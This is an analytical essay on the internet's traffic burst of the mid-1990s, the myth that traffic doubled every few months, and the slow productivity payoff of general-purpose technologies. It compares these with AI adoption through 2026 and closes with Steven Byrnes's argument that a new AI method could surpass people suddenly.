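ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for the first version of the internet, the ARPANET, which linked four sites by the end of 1969. It used packet switching, which cuts messages into small pieces that share the same lines, whereas a telephone call keeps a circuit to itself. By 1973 the network had about 2,000 users. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) reports that email, which the designers hadn't planned for, made up three-quarters of the traffic.

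In 1974 Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the design that became TCP/IP, a pair of protocols (rules for exchanging data) that let separate networks work as one. IP passes packets of data from network to network but may lose some, so TCP detects the missing packets and resends them. The ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in 1983, when it had only a few hundred computers.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) opened another network, the NSFNET, in 1986 to connect its supercomputer centers. Within a year, demand overloaded its backbone, the long-distance lines that joined regional and campus networks. Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, rebuilt the backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI. The ARPANET closed in 1990, and by 1992 the NSFNET's lines were about 800 times faster than the original ones. Merit's final report on the project, *NSFNET*, counts 217 connected networks in July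 1988 and more than 50,000 in April 1995.

The NSF required traffic on its backbone to support research and education, which ruled out ordinary commercial use. Commercial carriers built their own networks, and in 1991 several of them set up an exchange where they could pass traffic to one another. The NSF relaxed its rule and then decided to stop running a backbone. Merit's *The NSFNET Phenomenon* explains that the NSF gave regional networks money to buy service from commercial carriers, which had to connect with one another at new exchange points. The NSF shut down its backbone on April 30, 1995.

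Meanwhile, the network had become much easier to use. Tim Berners-Lee, at the European physics laboratory CERN, released the World Wide Web in 1991. In 1993 a group at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that put pictures and text on the same page and soon ran on ordinary personal computers. Several of its programmers later built the Netscape browser, and their company sold shares to the public in August 1995.

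### The jump in traffic

Coffman and Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T, estimated how much data the US backbones carried each December. The last column below shows how much they would have carried if traffic had doubled every year after 1990.

| December | Traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 8 |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 16 |
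| 1995 | unknown | 32 |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 64 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 128 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 256 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 512 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 1,024 |

Until 1994 traffic followed the doubling almost exactly. Over the next two years it grew 92-fold instead of fourfold. At the earlier rate, that growth would have taken

log₂ 92 ≈ 6.5 years

so by the end of 1996 traffic was about 4.5 years ahead of its trend. It then went back to roughly doubling each year, but it kept the lead. Without the burst, it would have reached 1,500 terabytes a month only in the middle of 2001.

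The source of the data changed in the middle of the jump, which is a reason to doubt the figures. Merit had metered all the traffic that entered the NSFNET. NANOG's *Traffic stats show the transition is really happening!* (1995), a notice to network operators, reported in January that the counts were falling as traffic moved to the new system. After the handover, nobody metered all the traffic. The large carriers kept their figures private, and a message in NANOG (1996) complained that traffic statistics had become "proprietary".

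In *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) had to estimate total traffic from incomplete data. The main public exchange points carried about 500 terabytes a month in mid-1996. They guessed that half of all traffic never left its first carrier, and that 40 percent of the rest crossed private links between carriers. The public exchanges would then have carried 30 percent of all traffic, which implies a total of about 1,700 terabytes a month. MCI claimed to carry 250 terabytes a month at that time. If its share was 20 to 30 percent, as people believed, the total was only 830 to 1,250 terabytes. The paper's figure for December 1996 is lower than its main estimate for six months earlier, so all these numbers are rough.

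The 1994 figure also needs correction because, by one estimate, the NSFNET carried only 70 percent of internet traffic that year. Total traffic would then have been about 23 terabytes and the rise 64-fold, which puts traffic 4 years ahead of trend instead of 4.5. *NSFNET growth until 1995*, by Cox and Patterson, gives 18.5 terabytes for a slightly larger backbone in December 1994, but using that figure changes the lead over trend by only about two months.

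Traffic had been doubling every year, so a factor-of-two error in the 1996 estimate changes the result by only one year. The burst was therefore probably equal to between 3 and 5.5 years of growth at the earlier rate. That is somewhat more than AlexNet's jump in image recognition, but well short of the ten-year minimum AI Impacts set for counting a jump.

The choice of baseline could matter more. Merit's closing statistics show that the number of packets on the NSFNET grew more than fivefold in 1988 and again in 1989, after the faster lines opened. Starting the trend in January 1988 raises its average to 2.8-fold a year and shortens the burst to about 2.5 years. But some of that early growth was probably traffic moving over from the ARPANET, so the doubling of the early 1990s is the better baseline.

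Engineers who were there mostly remember a burst of growth. Odlyzko asked them about it on a mailing list in 2010, and according to his summary, quoted in a reply by Young (2010), the burst surprised them. Cerf, then at MCI, wrote in November 1997 that the company's traffic was doubling each year, after rising sixfold the year before. A former manager at another carrier, however, remembered growth of 50 to 70 percent every six months from 1990 to the end of 1996, with no sudden change. The manager's account covers only one company's equipment and was given many years later.

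### Steady doubling from a tiny base

Steady doubling can explain much of the growth that looked sudden to the public, who noticed it late. The internet had 213 host computers in August 1981 and 3.9 million in October 1994, an 18,000-fold increase that works out to slightly more than doubling every year on average. It added 1.8 million of those hosts in the last twelve months, almost as many as in all the earlier years together, which is the pattern that yearly doubling produces.

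The growth rate had even been falling. *WAN TCP growth trends*, a 1994 study by Vern Paxson, found that the number of hosts grew by 140 percent a year on average between 1981 and the start of 1992, but by only 85 percent a year over the three years to October 1993. In 1993, as Mosaic was spreading, a careful forecaster using that series would have expected growth to keep slowing.

The burst barely showed in the number of hosts, which kept doubling each year from October 1994 to July 1996. Traffic grew 92-fold while the number of hosts only about quadrupled, so traffic per host must have risen more than twentyfold. The change shows more clearly in the number of registered domain names, which doubled in the year to October 1994, then quadrupled from 120,000 to 488,000 in the year to July 1996, as companies registered their own.

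So someone tracking one reasonable measure of the internet could have seen nothing unusual during the whole episode, even as another measure grew tenfold a year.

### Why the burst came in 1995

Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the burst to two closely related causes: millions of new users joined, and browsers made the network more valuable to each of them. Web pages also carried pictures, which take far more data than text. The end of the ban on commercial use also contributed, because businesses could now sell to these users and carriers could profit from the extra traffic.

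Evidence from networks that were already well connected suggests that new users, at home and at work, were the main source of the burst in traffic. SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, grew about 2.5-fold a year throughout the 1990s. Traffic coming into the University of Waterloo in Canada rose about fivefold between November 1994 and November 1996, while backbone traffic rose 92-fold. Students and professors got and used browsers as early as anyone, but their traffic kept growing at close to its old rate. The browser probably increased traffic more by attracting new users than by changing what existing users did.

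A rough calculation shows how much home users could add. By early 1998 there were about 20 million home accounts, each online for about 25 hours a month and receiving about 5,000 bits a second while connected:

20 × 10⁶ × 25 × 3,600 × 5,000 / 8 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is about 1,100 terabytes a month, nearly seventy times what the whole NSFNET carried in December 1994, and all of it came through slow modems.

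These people could join quickly because most of what they needed was already there. They had telephone lines, and many had a computer and a modem. AOL, CompuServe and Prodigy already sold online services to homes, and began to add internet access around 1995. The NSFNET backbone also had spare capacity, with its fastest lines running at about 5 percent of capacity in late 1994. Equipment already in place that a new use can exploit at once is often called an overhang, and the internet had a large one in 1994.

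The overhang ran out within about two years. Several engineers who answered Odlyzko said a shortage of capacity was a major reason growth slowed in 1997. Makers of routers and optical equipment didn't yet have the technology to handle so much traffic, and local telephone companies were slow to supply lines. Carriers then added capacity rapidly in 1997 and 1998, but traffic went on merely doubling, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation. Much of the one-time gain from connecting homes and offices had probably already happened.

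### How the Web overtook Gopher and FTP

On the internet, the Web replaced older ways of finding and fetching information. FTP, the file transfer protocol, dated from the 1970s and worked well for people who knew which computer held the file they wanted. Gopher, which the University of Minnesota released in 1991, let users browse files on many computers through text menus.

In June 1993 the Web still looked minor. Berners-Lee (1993), in *Latest NSFnet trends*, counted about 75 registered Web servers and noted that FTP carried far more data. The next month, Wiggins (1993), in *PS chart*, ranked services by their share of the packets on the NSFNET. FTP came first with 22 percent, Gopher was eleventh with about 1.2 percent, and the Web was twenty-first with 0.276 percent. Wiggins, who coordinated Gopher at Michigan State University, noted that Gopher was still well ahead of the Web but added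 that the Web was "really beginning to take off".

Web traffic on the backbone grew 187-fold between January and December 1993, doubling about every six weeks. Total traffic grew at its usual pace that year because the Web was still so small that its growth hardly affected the total. In 1994 the Web was second only to FTP, so it must have passed Gopher within about a year and a half of Wiggins's count. In April 1995, the NSFNET's last month, the Web passed FTP in packets and was just behind it in bytes.

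Users could switch to the Web without giving up the older services, because Mosaic could open Gopher menus and FTP archives too. The University of Minnesota may also have hurt Gopher by announcing in 1993 that it would charge some users of its server software, while CERN gave up its rights to the Web's. In Adner and Kapoor's terms, the Web's complements were ready and the old technology offered little competition.

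The Web spread unusually fast, even for the internet. Odlyzko writes in *Internet growth* that new internet products and services still took about a decade to become widespread, with the Web and browsers as the notable exception.

### How TCP/IP beat the official standards

TCP/IP also had a rival, and for about ten years governments and many large companies expected it to win. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a full set of networking standards that any manufacturer could follow. Many officials saw TCP/IP as a research project to use until OSI was ready. From 1990 the US government required its agencies to ask for OSI when they bought new network equipment.

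By then TCP/IP was too widely used to replace. From 1983 it came free with a popular version of the Unix operating system, and by 1986 it ran on most campus networks in the United States. In 1985–86 the NSF required it on the NSFNET, so every university that wanted to connect had to use it. Merit's final report quotes an IBM manager saying that the company's large computers couldn't connect properly to research networks because those networks ran TCP/IP. Learning the protocol was one of IBM's reasons for joining the project.

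OSI's committees produced long, complicated standards that were expensive to turn into working products. Agencies could satisfy the US rule by buying OSI software and then keep using TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. Some of OSI's ideas survived in the internet, including a routing method that many large carriers still use.

OSI had official support and a more orderly design, but each year it was late, more people connected to the internet, which already worked. Expert agreement that a new technology should replace an established one doesn't guarantee that it will.

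Experts were also wrong about the internet as a whole. As late as 1993 and 1994, people planning for an "information superhighway" generally expected a mix of many kinds of network, and companies lost large sums on interactive television. The planners were right that homes would soon have data connections, but few foresaw that the internet would carry everything.

Even the internet's protocols became hard to replace once it had grown. In 1983 the managers of the ARPANET could order a few hundred computers to switch protocols. In the 1990s engineers designed IPv6, a new version of IP with room for far more addresses, but by then nobody could give such an order. In 2025 only about half of Google's users reached it over IPv6.

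### The belief in doubling every three months

During the burst, traffic did double every three or four months, but people kept repeating the figure for years after it stopped being true. In 1998 the US Commerce Department reported that traffic "doubles every 100 days". Coffman and Odlyzko traced that claim to a company's white paper with no data later than 1996. Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, who ran the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that the supply of optical fiber could not possibly keep up with such growth.

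US internet traffic could not have doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Doubling at that rate means a 16-fold increase each year, or almost 17-million-fold in six years. US backbones carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so they would have carried 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Each of the 150 million American users would have been receiving about 5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day.

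Some evidence seemed to support the belief. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. Its records show that traffic then rose by less than a third, but JANET said in a press release that the new capacity was filling up briskly. The rush to add capacity in 1997 and 1998 also made the belief more plausible, because outsiders could easily mistake growth in network capacity for growth in traffic.

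Many experienced engineers knew that traffic was growing more slowly than claimed, because they could see how much other carriers were sending them and what equipment suppliers were delivering. They told Odlyzko that they kept quiet partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because the inflated claims helped them win money for new equipment. Genuity, a smaller carrier, decided not to publish its own growth rate in case customers thought it was falling behind competitors. AT&T's internet division was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year while two of AT&T's own researchers were publishing evidence that it doubled. When Odlyzko corrected the division's staff at the end of 2000, many seemed disappointed, although the news meant that AT&T's market share was growing, not shrinking. According to CAIDA, an internet research group, real growth figures took five years to emerge,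 and then only indirectly, from sales of hardware and bandwidth.

The mistake was expensive because it compounded. A company that builds for 16-fold annual growth when traffic only doubles each year has eight times too much capacity after one year and 64 times too much after two. Nobody built quite that much, but Neowin's *wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut* reports that the belief led more than a dozen companies to build expensive networks.

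Telecommunications shares crashed in 2000, when investors realized that the capacity already built or under construction far exceeded demand. Coffman and Odlyzko found no sudden slowdown in traffic that could have caused the crash. At Telstra, Australia's largest carrier, internet traffic had doubled almost exactly every year from November 1997 to November 2000. WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET had done much to spread the story of explosive growth, filed for bankruptcy in 2002 after an accounting fraud came to light. Its network was real and traffic on it was still growing, but far too slowly to justify what the industry had spent.

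## How long the internet took to affect the economy, and how AI compares

The dates don't fit very well with the common view that the internet raised US productivity growth in the mid-1990s. Growth rose at about the same time as the burst of internet traffic in 1995 and 1996, before most people or companies had done much with the internet, and it slowed again while the internet was still spreading.

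### Productivity, homes online and shopping

Labor productivity is the value of what people produce in an hour of work, adjusted for inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* splits growth in labor productivity into three sources: more equipment per hour worked, changes in workers' education and experience, and multifactor productivity, which is whatever growth remains. Economists often use multifactor productivity as a measure of technological progress. All figures are percent per year.

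| Period | From more equipment | From workers' education and experience | Multifactor productivity | Total labor productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–81 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| 1981–97 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 2005–18 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Counting the boom from 1995 instead of a later year makes it look slightly weaker. The yearly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth* average 2.9 percent from 1995 through 2004 and 1.4 percent from 2005 through 2018. According to Gordon and Sayed (2024), productivity in private business grew 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s, the slowest decade on record.

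The years of fast productivity growth left a modest gain. By 2005, workers produced about 13 percent more per hour than they would have if productivity had kept growing at its 1981–97 rate. By 2018, the gain had shrunk to about 9 percent because productivity growth had fallen below that rate.

US households connected to the internet gradually. In government surveys, a little under a fifth were online in 1997, 42 percent in 2000 and 55 percent in 2003. The share passed 70 percent around 2010 and reached 90 percent around 2021.

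Shopping moved online even more slowly. The Census Bureau's figures begin with the last quarter of 1999, when Americans made 0.64 percent of their retail purchases online. The share was only about 11 percent at the end of 2019. It jumped to about 16 percent in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed shops, and has risen little since. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 17.9 percent (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly 18% of US retail sales were online in the third quarter*). The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) gave 17.1 percent for the quarter before, but the bureau has since revised its data, which probably explains most of the difference.

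In Fisher and Pry's terms, the ratio of online to other sales grew 34-fold in just under 27 years, or about 14 percent a year. At that rate online shopping would take 33 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market, longer than the 26-year median on their list. It may never reach 90 percent, because the total includes cars and gasoline, which people seldom buy online. But online sales made up almost a third of the increase in retail spending over the past year, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026).

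In 1997, four homes in five had no connection, and more than two years later online shops made less than 1 percent of retail sales. The internet can't have caused much of the early speed-up in productivity growth. Computers are a better explanation, because companies had been buying them since the early 1980s, and computer and chip makers were improving their products very quickly. The internet probably helped more after 2000. But productivity growth fell by more than half after 2005, when most online shopping and nearly all smartphone use were still to come.

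### Why electric motors took forty years to pay

Economists call steam engines, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies, because they have uses across the economy and need complementary changes before they raise productivity. The best-known account of this delay is *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 essay in which the economic historian Paul David asked why computers hadn't yet raised productivity and compared them with electric motors.

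Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply more than half until around 1920. The design of factory buildings was a major reason for the delay. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts along the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners packed the machines close to the engine, often on several floors, and the shafts had to turn even when only one machine was in use.

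Factories went electric in three steps:

1. Owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel and changed little else.
2. They installed several motors, each turning a short shaft for a group of machines.
3. They gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build cheaper one-story factories, and stop one machine for repair without stopping the others.

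Most of the gain came from the third step, which worked best in a new building. Owners had little reason to abandon a factory that still made money, electricity was expensive until power companies grew, and few engineers knew how to design the new kind of factory. In the 1920s, annual productivity growth in US manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher than in the decade before. David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of that increase.

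Steam took even longer. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. His explanation, simpler than David's, is that the industries that used steam early were a small part of the economy. A technology that doubles productivity in 2 percent of the economy raises the total by only about 2 percent.

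David's comparison held up well at first, since the computer boom began about five years after he published it. But the boom lasted about ten years, while electricity kept raising productivity for decades.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing a company also distorts the productivity statistics. Suppose 100 workers make goods worth $10 million a year, and their company assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around a new technology. Output falls to $9 million for the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. But the statistics leave out the valuable new methods the ten workers developed. If those methods later let the 100 workers produce $11 million a year, measured productivity rises by 22 percent from its low point, although the company makes only 10 percent more than it did at the start.

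Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the line, which dips and then climbs. Early on, the statistics count the work of reorganizing but not the result. Later they count the extra goods but not the earlier investment that helped produce them. After adjusting for the hidden investment connected with computers and software, the economists estimated that US multifactor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. They inferred the size of that investment partly from stock prices, which can be badly wrong, as in 2000.

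Someone who believes in a technology can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result, because a useless technology would also show costs and no gains in its early years. The theory can be tested only if someone measures the spending on reorganization.

In July 2026 Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, published an estimate of the J-curve for personal computers. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the results. Peng counted from 1981, when PCs went on the mass market, and compared industries over time. Investment in computers and communications slightly reduced productivity growth for the first four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in year 12 at about 0.6 percentage points a year. The nationwide productivity boom took 15 years. In 1994, just after the estimated peak, national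 productivity grew by only 0.7 percent, so gains of this size are easy to miss in national figures. If ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 corresponds to 1981, AI's gains would appear around 2030 and peak around 2034.

Peng found that each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of other investment, in software, data systems and reorganization. The industries that gained most spent heavily on redesigning their work, and they weren't always the earliest buyers. For AI, an Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of such spending in 2026, while the five biggest builders of data centers plan up to $828 billion of capital spending. At Peng's ratio for PCs, that would require $1.4 trillion of other investment. The comparison is very rough, because those data centers serve the whole world and some of the $828 billion has nothing to do with AI. Still, it suggests that companies are reorganizing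 much more slowly than the hardware is arriving.

Investors can lose heavily when they expect the payoff too soon. *How the AI Boom is like the Internet Boom* (Faster, Please!, 2025) describes the economist Dan Cao's model of the dot-com bubble. In the model, share prices fell because gains in the technology sector were slow to reach other industries, which could happen even if the technology was as good as investors had hoped.

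### Krugman and the fax machine

In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would soon slow, and that by about 2005 its effect on the economy would prove "no greater than the fax machine's". He reasoned that most people have nothing to say to each other, which he saw as a flaw in Metcalfe's law, the idea that a network's value depends on the number of possible connections among its users. For n users that number is n(n − 1)/2, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the connections.

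He was wrong about growth. Internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year, and the share of American homes online more than doubled between 1998 and 2005. People did have things to say to each other, and they also wanted to shop, read and watch videos online, none of which depends on how many pairs of users want to talk.

Twenty-five years later, Krugman admitted the mistake but argued that the skeptics had been right about the economy. He compared productivity growth over 25-year periods and found no great boom after the internet arrived. The official figures in the table above match his finding. Labor productivity grew by an average of 2.1 percent a year from 1997 to 2018, compared with 2.2 percent over the whole period since 1948.

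Krugman accepts that official statistics miss the value of free services, such as live music on YouTube, but points out that they also missed much of the benefit of better sanitation and cleaner air. He also notes that about one in five US households had a washing machine around 1920 and nearly all had or could use one by 1970, and he doubts that broadband made a bigger difference than that. Most of what people buy is physical goods or in-person services, which the internet changed less.

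His case is persuasive about productivity, but it can't show what would have happened without the internet, and the years after 2005 included a severe financial crisis. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), Krugman warns against relying only on electrification as a guide to AI, because the computer boom came late and then ended disappointingly early.

### AI after four years

People have taken up AI faster than they took up the internet. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed working-age Americans since August 2024 about generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code. Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 had used it after about two years, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, whereas the internet had reached 20 percent after two years and the PC 20 percent after three. Their paper, *The Rapid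 Adoption of Generative AI*, found that AI's lead over the PC was smaller at work than in overall use.

In August 2026, 60.8 percent of working-age adults used generative AI, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported a share of 54.6 percent a year earlier, up 10 points from the year before. Growth has therefore slowed, as it did for the internet once about half of American homes were online.

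Most people still use AI for only a small part of their work. In the August survey, 40.5 percent of workers used it for their jobs, but it was involved in only 5.3 percent of all working hours. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives 6.3 percent for the previous quarter, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. The drop to 5.3 percent may be noise, since each survey covers only about 5,000 people. Surveys also differ on the trend. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* cites one in which use at work has fallen. It also finds that only a quarter of users use AI every day.

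For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that worker's occupation, then asked which ones the worker did and which involved AI. More than 20 percent of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent used it in only one out of six. AI use did not pass 70 percent for any single task. They call this "widespread but shallow". Workers who had used AI for longer also used it for more tasks, so adoption may deepen as people learn.

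Estimates of how many businesses use AI differ widely. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three surveys, including a Census Bureau survey of companies and an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, and TechInformed summarized the results. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives newer Census figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) covers payments for AI products.

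| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch | US companies using AI, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| FRED Blog | US businesses paying for AI, September 2026 | more than 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Companies using AI in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% |
| TechInformed | Share of the US labor force at companies that have adopted AI | 78% |

Company size explains much of the spread. If one company with 900 workers adopts AI and nine companies with ten workers each do not, 10 percent of companies have adopted it, but 91 percent of workers work at a company that has. The payments data also seem to come from Ramp, a business-card provider whose customers may not be typical.

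When the internet was at a similar age, businesses made only shallow use of it. The economists Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein found that at the end of 2000, about 89 percent of US workplaces with over 100 employees used the internet for basic tasks such as email and browsing. Only about 13 percent used it to change how they ran the business.

AI brings in much more money than the internet did at the same age. Internet advertising in the United States earned $4.6 billion in 1999. Home access would have brought in about $4.8 billion a year if each of the 20 million accounts open in early 1998 paid $20 a month. The two add up to a little under $20 billion in today's prices. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a rate of about $105 billion a year in August 2026, though their customers are worldwide and the internet figure leaves out business connections. Investment is higher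 too. American telecommunications companies spent roughly $120 billion at their peak in 2000. That is a little under $240 billion in today's prices, less than a third of what the five biggest AI spenders plan to spend in 2026.

### AI in the productivity figures

US labor productivity rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's estimate a month earlier, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was lower, and the figure may change again. Productivity growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. AI can't explain all of the faster growth, because ChatGPT came out three years into the later period.

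Workers' own reports suggest that AI already makes a small contribution. Bick and colleagues ask people who used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the saving rose from 1.4 percent of all working hours in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in the spring of 2026. In August it was 2.1 percent. If 5.3 percent of hours involve AI and the same work would otherwise have taken another 2.1 percent, AI cuts the time for that work by

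2.1 / (5.3 + 2.1) ≈ 28 percent

If workers spent all the time they saved on equally useful work, AI would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. That is nearly as much as Peng's estimate for PCs at their peak, and it would have come about eight years sooner.

However, nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on their company's productivity over the past three years. Workers' reports of saved time could still be accurate. Workers may use that time to leave early or rest, or they may save time on drafts that a colleague then has to correct. They may also misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is again about half a point a year, far less than the 1.6-point speed-up of 1997–2005.

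### Slow adoption or a quality threshold

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI will take decades to have a big effect. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that companies had to reorganize to profit from general-purpose technologies (GPTs) such as steam, electricity and PCs, and will have to do the same for AI. He also counts three earlier booms in stocks and in enthusiasm for automation, which ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and expects the present one to end the same way. Hanson says nobody needs to follow the technical details to see this, which is the weakest part of his case because the length of the delay depends on what the technology can do.

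In late 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that products lag behind what models can do, and that adoption lags behind products. The technology of the Web was mostly in place by the mid-1990s, but web applications took another one or two decades to reach their potential. They also think unreliable systems are often useless, such as a food-delivery app that works only 80 percent of the time.

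Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) accepts that adoption can cause real delays, but argues that it can also be swift once a technology is good enough. Some arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a company gains $1 each time an AI agent completes a task and loses $10 each time it fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average gain per task is

p − 10(1 − p)

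which is positive only when p is above about 91 percent. Improving the agent from 60 to 90 percent gives this company no reason to adopt it. Improving it from 90 to 95 percent turns a loss of 10 cents per task into a gain of 45 cents.

Narayanan and colleagues' example of a delivery app involves the same threshold, so the two sides disagree mainly about what happens after AI crosses it. Many companies will adopt AI at about the same time if failures cost them similar amounts, but adoption will spread over years if a mistake costs one company a few cents and gets another sued. Gradual adoption seems more realistic for the economy as a whole, though adoption could still be sudden within an occupation.

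The 2026 figures show some evidence of this kind of rapid change. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled in about eight months, while the share of working-age Americans using AI grew by only six percentage points in a year. Heavier use by existing customers, especially businesses, probably explains most of the difference. Counting users can miss most of a sudden change in use, as counting host computers did during the internet's burst.

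### Where the comparison fails

AI reaches people through devices and networks they already have. A family that wanted the internet in 1995 often needed a computer costing around $2,000 and a modem, while a family today needs only an account to use a chatbot. The management researcher Andrew McAfee, whom Hanson quotes, expects AI to have its effects sooner than earlier technologies did, both for this reason and because people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson answers that companies need much more than these advantages to profit from AI.

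This difference removes only part of the delay that Peng found for PCs. She attributes that delay to expensive components, applications that were useful only once many people had joined, and reorganization. The second cause largely doesn't apply to AI, since a chatbot is useful to someone whose friends don't have one. But AI still requires reorganization, which caused most of the delay for PCs.

Unlike electric motors, AI can help with some of that work. Much of the $1.70 that companies spent for each dollar of PC hardware went on software and data systems, and LLMs already write software and translate old programs into new languages. They can also explain a new system to its users. But somebody still has to decide who does which job, and the workers have to agree. In a 2026 survey that Lichtenberg cites, 29 percent of knowledge workers admitted to sabotaging their company's AI plans, though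 an AI vendor helped run the survey, which is some reason to doubt the number. Bick and colleagues also found low use of AI in some work involving care or safety, and suggest that liability may limit it.

AI also changes while companies are adapting to it, which could lengthen the delay. The internet's basic protocols stayed much the same after 1983, so a company could build on them for decades. A company that redesigned its work around the models of 2024 had very different models two years later, and may wait before redesigning its work again. Software companies can reorganize cheaply and often, so they could well see large gains before 2030, but a hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and staff each time it changes how it works.

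## Whether a new AI method would take over suddenly

Companies may need years to reorganize around AI, but a laboratory can switch methods as soon as it has a better one. How sudden the switch would look depends mostly on what the new method can do a year or two beforehand. If it is already only slightly worse than LLMs, specialists will expect the switch. Steven Byrnes, whose objections to LLMs appeared above, thinks the new method will look like a minor research topic until shortly before it surpasses people at almost everything. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people who work on AI safety and governance instead see a smooth path from LLMs to superintelligence.

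### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes set out his case in 2025. It goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence has a fairly simple core. The human brain's design fits into about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. Much of our thinking happens in the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, and the same cortex invented farming, computers and rockets.
2. LLMs don't have this core. Imitating human text was a shortcut that made them useful quickly.
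3. A method that does have the core can't take the same shortcut. Like AlphaZero, it has to work its way up from nothing, so it does little of interest until nearly all its essential parts are in place.
4. Once it can do intellectual work that LLMs can't, almost nothing is missing. Byrnes guesses that between 0 and 30 person-years of research would then separate it from superintelligence.
5. Developers could cover that last distance by giving the system more neurons, running it faster and making copies that share what they learn.

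Thirty person-years is six months of work for sixty people. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on LLMs, puts millions of person-years of research in the same gap. Byrnes expects the last stage to take two years at most, and thinks a single training run might pass both marks within a week. AI systems that improve themselves could shorten the process, but his argument doesn't depend on them. When he wrote, he thought all this would probably happen in 5 to 25 years.

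He also expects the new method to need very little hardware. He guesses that training a human-level system would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so that means 2 × 10^22. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 10^15 FLOP a second at top speed, would get most of the way in two weeks:

10 × 10^15 × 1.2 × 10^6 = 1.2 × 10^22

Many university departments could afford that much computation. By the common estimate, it is about a fiftieth of what the brain does in its first thirty years, so this part of the argument depends on the brain needing less computation than people usually think.

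One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes concedes that big, profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered for years, but cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. An LLM has since done much of the work of proving it, which counts against his argument. Mowshowitz adds that more AI proofs have followed, some from Google.

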